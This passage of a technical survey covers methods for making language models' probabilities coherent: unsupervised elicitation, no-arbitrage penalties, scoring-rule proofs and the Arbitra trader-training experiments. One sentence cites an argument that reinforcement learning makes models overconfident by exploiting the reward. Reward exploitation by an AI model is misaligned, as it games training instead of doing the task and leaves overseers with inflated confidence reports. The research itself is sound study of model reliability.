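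The method fails when nothing leads the model to the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. On a more practical task, they used it to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, this version matched one trained with those labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

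A misleading concept can also stand out more than the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including one related to internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about mathematics. Adding labels for easier questions or combining many probes helped only in some cases.

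### The pretrained model as a prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why a model can improve without labels. For a list of questions with one answer each, the joint probability is the model's probability for the first answer, times its probability for the second given the first, and so on to the end. Qiu and colleagues call the logarithm of this joint probability the list's coherence. Unlike de Finetti's coherence, which treats the sceptic and the believer alike, this measure can favour one of them. The preference comes from the pretrained model, which serves as the prior.

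The order of the questions must not matter, which is a no-arbitrage condition. If the model is asked about A first and gives probabilities of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B given A, the probability of "A and B" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If it is asked about B first and gives 0.4 for B and 0.7 for A given B, the probability is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A trader can then assemble a claim on "A and B" at a price of 0.28 and sell it at 0.30. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real language models meet this condition only approximately.

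In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% have mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on chips, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more common than mayonnaise on chips, both at 35%. But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both.

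With many questions there are too many lists to compare, so Qiu and colleagues use a standard technique, Gibbs sampling. The program picks a question at random, discards its answer and takes the model's probabilities for a new one given all the other answers. It raises those probabilities to a power *β*, rescales them to add up to 1 and draws the new answer from them. They restate the standard proof that each list eventually appears in proportion to its joint probability raised to the power *β*. With *β* = 4, the list with mayonnaise twice would have a share of 68% instead of 30%.

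The proof requires that the program can reach every list by changing one answer at a time. The sauces don't meet this requirement, because nobody combines mayonnaise with anything else. A program that starts with mustard and ketchup will never find the more probable pair. If a few people did mix them, the program would eventually find that pair, but perhaps very slowly. A set of false beliefs that support one another could trap the program in the same way.

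Qiu and colleagues use this scheme to connect several existing methods. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and revise their arguments in response to each other, is the same procedure with two questions. Bootstrapping, in which a model reuses its own answers as examples, approximates the procedure when *β* is close to 1. Internal coherence maximisation has a slightly different objective because it predicts each answer from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

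The paper's guarantee concerns a mixture of labelled and unlabelled questions. Let *χ* be the base-2 logarithm of the joint probability, *N* the number of labelled questions and *δ* the chance that the guarantee fails. The accuracy on all the questions then differs from the accuracy on the labelled ones by at most

√((−2*χ* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/*δ*)) / 2*N*).

With 1,000 questions, 500 labels and *δ* = 0.05, the limit is 19 percentage points if the model gives each answer a probability of 0.99 after reading the earlier ones. If that probability is 0.9, the limit is 56 points, which is nearly useless. Another theorem shows that a worst-case lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available. They add that a better lower bound needn't mean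 better results in practice, and that they haven't compared their approach with other ways of discouraging complicated answers.

With no labels, the limit is infinite. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretraining data can replace labels, but give only a heuristic argument. In their experiments, a Llama model with one billion parameters improved from 24.9% to 35.6% on school mathematics after 40 rounds of sampling. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but knowing when to stop requires labels. Sampling from the evolving answers alone sometimes made the model collapse into a narrow set of responses, so they took half of each draw from the original prompt.

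### What breaks the tie

Contrast-consistent search depends on the assumption that, once researchers have removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature is knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes this assumption explicit. The experiments with Alice show how easily it can be false.

A few labels help, but they don't determine the other answers. A hundred unrelated yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists of answers, all of which satisfy the loss perfectly, and labelling ten of the questions still leaves 2⁹⁰. Inferring the remaining answers from the labelled ones requires information about how they are related. In the newer methods this comes from the pretrained model, so the model's prior selects the beliefs, while the rules of probability mostly exclude degenerate answers.

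Researchers disagree about whether the prior selects true beliefs. In response to the worry about conspiracy theories, Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining makes most consistent falsehoods improbable. The 90.9% score on common misconceptions supports this claim, although Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen the questions in training. The results of Canavan and colleagues are evidence against it. The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because Qiu and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the process that generates the answers. If the answers come from people writing web pages, and most pages about a remedy are written by its sellers, a prior that is excellent by this definition will favour the sellers' claims.

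## Training a language model against a trader

Internal coherence maximisation relies on a pretrained model to choose among consistent answers. A more direct way to use no-arbitrage in training is to penalise a model whenever its probabilities let a trader profit.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes taking such penalties from representation theorems. Each theorem gives rules that behaviour obeys if and only if some probabilities, some utility function, or both would explain it. A program can check the rules using only a model's answers to invented problems, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Because the rules are complete, a model that passes could not fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on those answers.

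Andrews derives three penalties. The first, from de Finetti's theorem, is the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar later measured this profit in 15 models.

The second tests choices between goods, using a theorem by the economist S. N. Afriat. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, the basket it rejected would have cost only $8, so each choice implies it prefers the basket it bought. No utility function that values more fruit can explain both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

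The third, from a theorem by Echenique and Saito, tests whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain a model's investments. Suppose the model buys more claims on rain than on sunshine when rain claims cost twice as much. If it dislikes risk, it must consider rain at least twice as likely as sunshine. If it then buys more claims on sunshine when the two cost the same, it must consider sunshine at least as likely as rain, which contradicts its first choice, so it fails the test. Passing would not reveal the model's own probabilities, because the second Vera, who valued money more in dry summers, would also pass, and the test would attribute the first Vera's credence to her.

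Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role within each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether forecasts made in different roles should agree. Different wordings of the same problem should get the same answer. Andrews also warns that a model with no violations could still have terrible beliefs and aims, so the penalties can only supplement other training.

### Why the penalty need not cost accuracy

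Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to more than 10 cm of snow and 0.55 to more than 5 cm. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both events. The table gives the total Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Snowfall | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 cm | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.080 |
| Between 5 and 10 cm | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Less than 5 cm | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.080 |

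The correction helps whatever the outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; final version 2009) proves that this always happens. The proof is short for the Brier score.

1. Treat each pair of forecasts as a point. The three possible outcomes are the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the coherent forecasts are the triangle with these corners. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome.

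2. Let *q* be the incoherent forecasts, *c* the nearest point of the triangle, and *w* any outcome. The angle at *c* between *q* and *w* is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from *c* towards *w* would stay inside the triangle and come closer to *q*.

3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from *q* to *w* is therefore at least the squared distance from *q* to *c* plus that from *c* to *w*. Moving from *q* to *c* improves the score by at least the squared distance moved, which is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 in the example.

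For other continuous proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a related measure, the Bregman divergence. They also prove the converse, that no other forecast scores at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) reports an extension to rules that don't just add up a score for each event, and weakens the continuity condition. Dragonevskiy points out that the geometric argument also works for a partial standard of coherence if the forecasts that meet it form a closed convex set containing every outcome.

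Staying incoherent therefore does not help a model minimise a proper score, and the penalty need not conflict with accuracy. But the theorem covers only the move to the nearest coherent forecasts. A model could also avoid the penalty by giving both amounts of snow a probability of 0.05, which would raise its Brier score from 0.205 to 1.805 if more than 10 cm fell. Training on the penalty alone does not favour either way of avoiding it.

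### Traders with limited reach

Dragonevskiy builds a training scheme, Arbitra, around traders who can combine only a few statements at a time. A trader of class *k* may bet on at most *k* statements connected by a known rule. With *k* = 2, the trader can bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. The second kind of bet enforces the law of one price, the rule that equivalent descriptions of a claim must have the same price. With *k* = 3, the trader can also exploit mistakes about statements joined by "and", or about chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C".

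The limit exists because full coherence is hard to check. If a model gives a probability of 1 to each of a hundred conditions on a school timetable, its prices are coherent only if some timetable meets them all. By contrast, among a hundred statements, a trader of class 2 has at most 4,950 pairs to check, and a trader of class 3 at most 161,700 triples.

A trader who can bet on only a few claims at a time will miss some incoherent prices. Suppose three people each vote yes or no, and a model gives a probability of 0.8 to each pair voting differently. Treat each probability as the price of a claim that pays 1 if that pair differs. Any two of these prices are coherent together, so a trader limited to two claims can't guarantee a profit. But at most two of the three pairs can differ, so a trader who sells all three claims collects 2.4 and owes at most 2.

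Dragonevskiy defines a model's understanding of a set of words by how little profit a trader of a given class can make from statements that use them. This unusual sense of "understanding" covers whether the model draws the right connections between statements, but not whether it knows what a word like "mountain" refers to. The definition leads to the testable prediction that training against traders of class *k* should make a model coherent on new examples of the rules those traders use, but not on rules that need *k* + 1 statements.

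The same framework limits how fast confidence can fall along a chain of reasoning. Suppose the starting claim has a price of 0.98 and the argument has ten steps, each using one extra premise priced at 0.99. If the model follows the rules exactly, the conclusion's price must be at least 1 − 0.02 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.88. This inequality sets only a minimum. Someone who gives a probability of 0.5 to Rex being a dog can coherently be almost certain that Rex is a mammal, because Rex might be a cat. Dragonevskiy suggests that a trader could also punish overconfidence in the conclusion, but the trader would need a further rule that sets a maximum.

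### Two authors, two prices

Dragonevskiy's main theoretical claim is that a model can predict text perfectly and still quote different prices for the same claim. Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. One always says that a certain lake is deeper than another, and the other always denies it. The first writes in a formal style 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, a correlation of 0.4 between style and author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author wrote a formal passage is

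(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

A perfect predictor therefore gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after a formal question about the lakes and 0.3 after an informal one. A trader who sells the claim at 0.7 in the formal style and buys it at 0.3 in the informal style keeps 0.4 whichever lake is deeper, or 0.2 for each of the two units staked. In general, a correlation of *ρ* gives prices of (1 + *ρ*)/2 and (1 − *ρ*)/2 and a profit of *ρ* per pair of claims. More text from the same authors would not change the prices. Within each style the prices are coherent, since "no" costs 0.3 when "yes" costs 0.7.

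One objection is that the predictor has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who wrote a passage and a good predictor should use it. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that when people use the model to answer questions, they choose the style freely, so the choice carries no information about the lakes. The training objective never compares answers across styles, so the model has no way to learn that they should match.

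The reply shows that predicting text and answering questions are different jobs, but not that the predictor has inconsistent beliefs. Log loss is a proper score, so each price is the predictor's best estimate of the chance that the author of this particular passage will say yes. Those are different events in the two styles, and a coherent forecaster can price them differently. The trader profits because the user treats both answers as prices of one claim about lakes. Filbry and colleagues make the related point about their test with different descriptions that the rules of probability have nothing to apply to if a model attaches probabilities to descriptions instead of events.

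Someone also has to decide which prompts are equivalent. Formal and informal versions of the same question about lakes clearly are. A question written in the style of a flat-earth forum might be a request for an answer in character, and under Andrews's advice about fixed roles, it need not get the same answer as a question on a geography exam.

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives a different argument that text predictors are open to Dutch books, based on how they turn probabilities into answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These numbers are coherent if A and B exclude each other. But if the model always outputs its most likely word, it will answer "no" to A and to B but "yes" to "A or B". Goldstein allows that a model may avoid such problems within a single conversation, and distinguishes the "agent of the context",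 which exists only for that conversation, from the "agent of the model". A law-of-one-price bet between two conversations makes sense only if both involve the same agent. Training against such bets can be seen as an attempt to create that shared agent.

### A measurement that nearly ended the project

Before training anything, Dragonevskiy measured how incoherent some small models already were, and decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model. The test used 600 groups of related statements, some about invented things and some about facts such as capital cities and mountain heights. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and numbered options in Russian. Dragonevskiy took the prices from the probabilities each model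 gave to the first word of its answer.

| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit within one format | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Mean profit between the yes/no and true/false formats | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Statements with a profit above 0.25 between those formats | 25.0% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

All four medians were below the threshold, so the original plan had failed by its own rule. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for bets within one format, then found the larger profits in bets between formats and designed new experiments around them.

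The 7B model's inconsistencies were concentrated in a few subjects. The trader's median profit was zero on statements about capital cities, but 0.43 per unit on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers. A trader can make at most 0.5 from a pair of prices, when the model is certain of two contradictory statements, so the model was often both very sure and very inconsistent on mountains and rivers.

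The argument about two authors predicts the profits between formats, but they are weak evidence for it. Dragonevskiy noticed them only afterwards, and the two formats differ in language as well as style, so a model that reads Russian less well than English could produce the same profits. Taking prices from a single word is also error-prone. In a first run, one of the Russian answer options clashed with the start of the Russian word for "true" and inverted the answers. Dragonevskiy found the fault because it created profits between formats, and discarded the run.

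### Agreement without truth

The first training experiment used the 1.5B model. Four control runs learned to answer factual questions with known answers. Four others had the same training plus a penalty equal to the best profit available to a trader of class 2. If *p* is the price of a statement, *n* the price of its negation, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the prices of one statement in two formats, the profits per unit staked are

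|*p* + *n* − 1|/2 and |*p*₁ − *p*₂|/2.

Dragonevskiy then tested the models on statements that had not appeared in training.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

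Training against the trader almost eliminated the profit on negations on average, but results differed between the four runs. In the best run, the profit on negations was 0.006 and accuracy was as good as in the control runs, at 85.5% on facts and 97.5% on chains. In two of the four runs, accuracy on chains fell to chance.

Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. The model either gave every statement a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. The trader can't profit from either. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, describe a similar problem in tests of logical consistency, where a model that never commits to a statement or its negation makes no mistakes but is useless. Their example measure is even easier to satisfy than the trader's test, because it penalises the probabilities of a statement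 and its negation only if they add up to more than 1. A model that gave them 0.2 and 0.3 would pass, although a trader could buy both claims for a total of 0.5 and collect 1.

### An anchor in known facts

The second experiment added a term to the training loss that ties the prices to known facts. For a statement with price *p* whose truth value *t* is known (1 if true, 0 if false), the loss became

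task loss + *λ* × (trader's profit) + *μ*(*p* − *t*)².

The last term is a Brier score, which Dragonevskiy calls an anchor. It also applies to negations, with 1 − *t* in place of *t*, but not to statements about invented things, for which 0.5 is a reasonable price. With the anchor, a model that answers 0.5 to everything incurs a penalty of 0.25*μ* on every anchored statement. The main version used *λ* = 0.3 and *μ* = 0.5, with ten runs for each condition.

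The median profit on negations was 0.0015, compared with 0.282 in the new control runs, and the mean profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116. Accuracy on facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% in the control runs, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Eight of the ten runs avoided collapse by Dragonevskiy's criteria, the minimum required for success. One of the other two narrowly missed the required accuracy on chains.

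To separate the effects of the trader and the anchor, Dragonevskiy trained another set of models with the anchor alone.

| | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The anchor alone more than halved the profit on negations, because it teaches the model that the negation of a true statement is false. Agreement between formats improved only with the trader. The trader therefore made the quotes agree with one another, but making them match the truth required the anchor and the factual questions.

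It is less clear how much the anchor helped prevent collapse, because the second experiment also saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and kept the one with the best combined score on accuracy and coherence. If a run collapsed, this rule could select a copy from before the collapse. The anchor appeared to stabilise four runs at the original trader weight of *λ* = 1, which averaged 95.1% accuracy on chains, but those runs also used the rule.

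It takes less compute to leave the model unchanged and move its answers to the nearest coherent ones afterwards. On the untrained model, this raised accuracy on pairs of negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on pairs of formats from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which concerns Brier scores rather than accuracy. If a true statement has prices of 0.6 and 0.1 in two formats, averaging them to 0.35 lowers the total Brier score from 0.97 to 0.845. But the model goes from one correct answer to none, because both prices are now below 0.5.

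Training against pairs of statements also lowered the profit on chains of comparisons, a rule that needs three statements. The profit was 0.0036 before training, 0.020 after training on facts alone, and 0.0015 after training with the trader and anchor. This goes against Dragonevskiy's prediction that training would not carry over to rules of a higher class, though the prediction had held for "and" in the first experiment. Dragonevskiy's explanation is that the benefit depends on the words rather than the rule, so a model that uses "higher than" consistently in pairs also does so in chains.

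### Learned traders and larger models

In these experiments, Dragonevskiy's program had a list of which statements contradicted each other, so it could calculate the trader's best bet directly. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a list, so a third experiment replaced the calculation with a small neural network that had to learn where to bet. In each round, the network divided its budget among four genuine opportunities and four decoys, such as a statement paired with the negation of an unrelated one. Its inputs included the prices and superficial clues, such as negation words and how many words two statements shared, but not which pairs were genuine.

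The network learned to put about 75% of its budget on genuine pairs, up from 50%. Training against it was about as effective as training against the exact calculation, bringing the profit to 0.000 on negations and 0.041 between formats, with 83.6% accuracy on facts. Accuracy on chains averaged only 73.5% and varied widely. The decoys were fairly easy to spot because unrelated statements tend to share fewer words, so the result doesn't show whether a trader could find contradictions between documents on the same subject.

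Training the 7B model with the same settings was less stable. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000 and the profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts and another narrowly failed the stability test. None of the four further runs collapsed, two with the trader's weight lowered to 0.15 and two with the anchor's raised to 0.8. This suggests that the balance between the two terms matters, though four runs are too few to show how reliably either change prevents collapse.

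The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from another family. Over six runs, it cut the mean profit on negations from 0.221 to 0.076 and the mean profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061. Accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% in the control runs. Dragonevskiy then tested the Phi models on a Russian phrase for "it is false that". Training had used only "it is not the case that". The median profit with the new phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control. With the familiar phrase it was almost zero, so the models had learned mostly about negation and partly about one way of writing it.

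All the test statements still came from the same kinds of template as the training statements. Dragonevskiy has not tested the method on ordinary prose or on models above 7 billion parameters, and says it does nothing about factual hallucination. The traders profit only from inconsistent beliefs, so a model that consistently held that the earth is flat would lose nothing to them.

### Certainty as an escape

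The 7B model's low profits within one format look less impressive given how close its prices were to 0 or 1. Dragonevskiy measured the informativeness of each price on a scale from 0, for a price of 0.5, to 1, for a price of 0 or 1. The untrained 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere. Even its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the rule, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 or 0.05. The 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

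A model that is certain of everything passes many tests automatically. If it gives a probability of 1 to A, to B and to "A and B", its prices satisfy the rule for "and" whether or not it knows anything about A or B. So part of the apparent gain in coherence in larger models was a gain in confidence. SmolLM3 was more sensible, in that it was much surer about real things than invented ones. Dragonevskiy suspects that the difference comes from how the Qwen models learned from human feedback. That would fit the argument in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) that supervised fine-tuning produces well-calibrated confidence, while common reinforcement learning methods make models overconfident because they exploit the reward.

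Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found the same effect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared its confidence on two-step questions with its confidence on the second step alone, given the answer to the first. The second step alone is easier, so the model's confidence on it should not be lower. When they asked the model to state its confidence, it broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, because its stated confidence was nearly always close to 1. When they asked each question 16 times and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed, it broke the rule 31% of the time. Matta and colleagues note that the 31% could reflect inconsistent beliefs, or only that repeated answers are a poor measure of belief.

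Asking about rival answers exposes this kind of certainty. Matta and colleagues added up the model's stated confidence in the different answers it had given to the same question. The totals should have been 1, but were off by 5.1 on average. A trader who could sell claims on all those answers would make a large profit, so an overconfident model avoids this loss only if the trader isn't allowed to bet on the alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses the same idea to correct overconfidence without training. The model generates rival answers, states its confidence in each separately, and then divides its original confidence by the total. If it gives 0.9 to its original answer and to each of two rivals, its confidence in the original falls to 0.9 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.33.

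Dragonevskiy also proposes letting a model quote separate buying and selling prices. The model could then express ignorance with a wide gap, and a price of 0.5 could mean that it has evidence for even odds. Other bettors, whose bets settle on known facts, would punish gaps that were too narrow for the evidence. The experiments did not include this part of the scheme.

### Other ways to train for consistency

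All these traders bet at prices quoted by a model that doesn't learn between bets. Another kind of trader exploits changes in those prices as the model learns. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most such a trader can be sure of winning when a model's current forecast differs from its expected forecast after seeing more data. If *D* is the largest difference between the two forecasts in the probability of any event, the trader can take a fraction *D*/(1 + *D*) of the model's initial wealth. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 9%. This can happen without either forecast being inaccurate.

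Kim and colleagues train against one form of this problem, the drift in a model's probabilities over its first few answers to a repeated question. They fine-tune the model with an extra loss term to make its probabilities stable from the first answer. This greatly reduced the drift without lowering accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Other researchers have tried to repair preferences or have proposed more general objectives. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu et al. (2025) refine and extend the data used to train a model to compare options, making its preferences more logically consistent while keeping them in line with people's. Andrews describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) that corrects exploitable probabilities and preferences after the model has produced them. Andrews also describes a proposal by Pres and colleagues (2026) to optimise consistency across related prompts directly.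 Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit on a whole set of forecasts as a reward. This would encourage a model to consider related events before answering, and the reward would be exact, without the errors that a learned reward model adds.

Coherence may also improve without any penalty for incoherence. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a forecasting model only for how its predictions turned out, and found that it also allowed less arbitrage on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. In Dragonevskiy's control runs, however, training on facts raised the profit on negations. This may be because training on settled facts rewards a model for moving towards certainty, while training on uncertain events penalizes it heavily for being sure and wrong.
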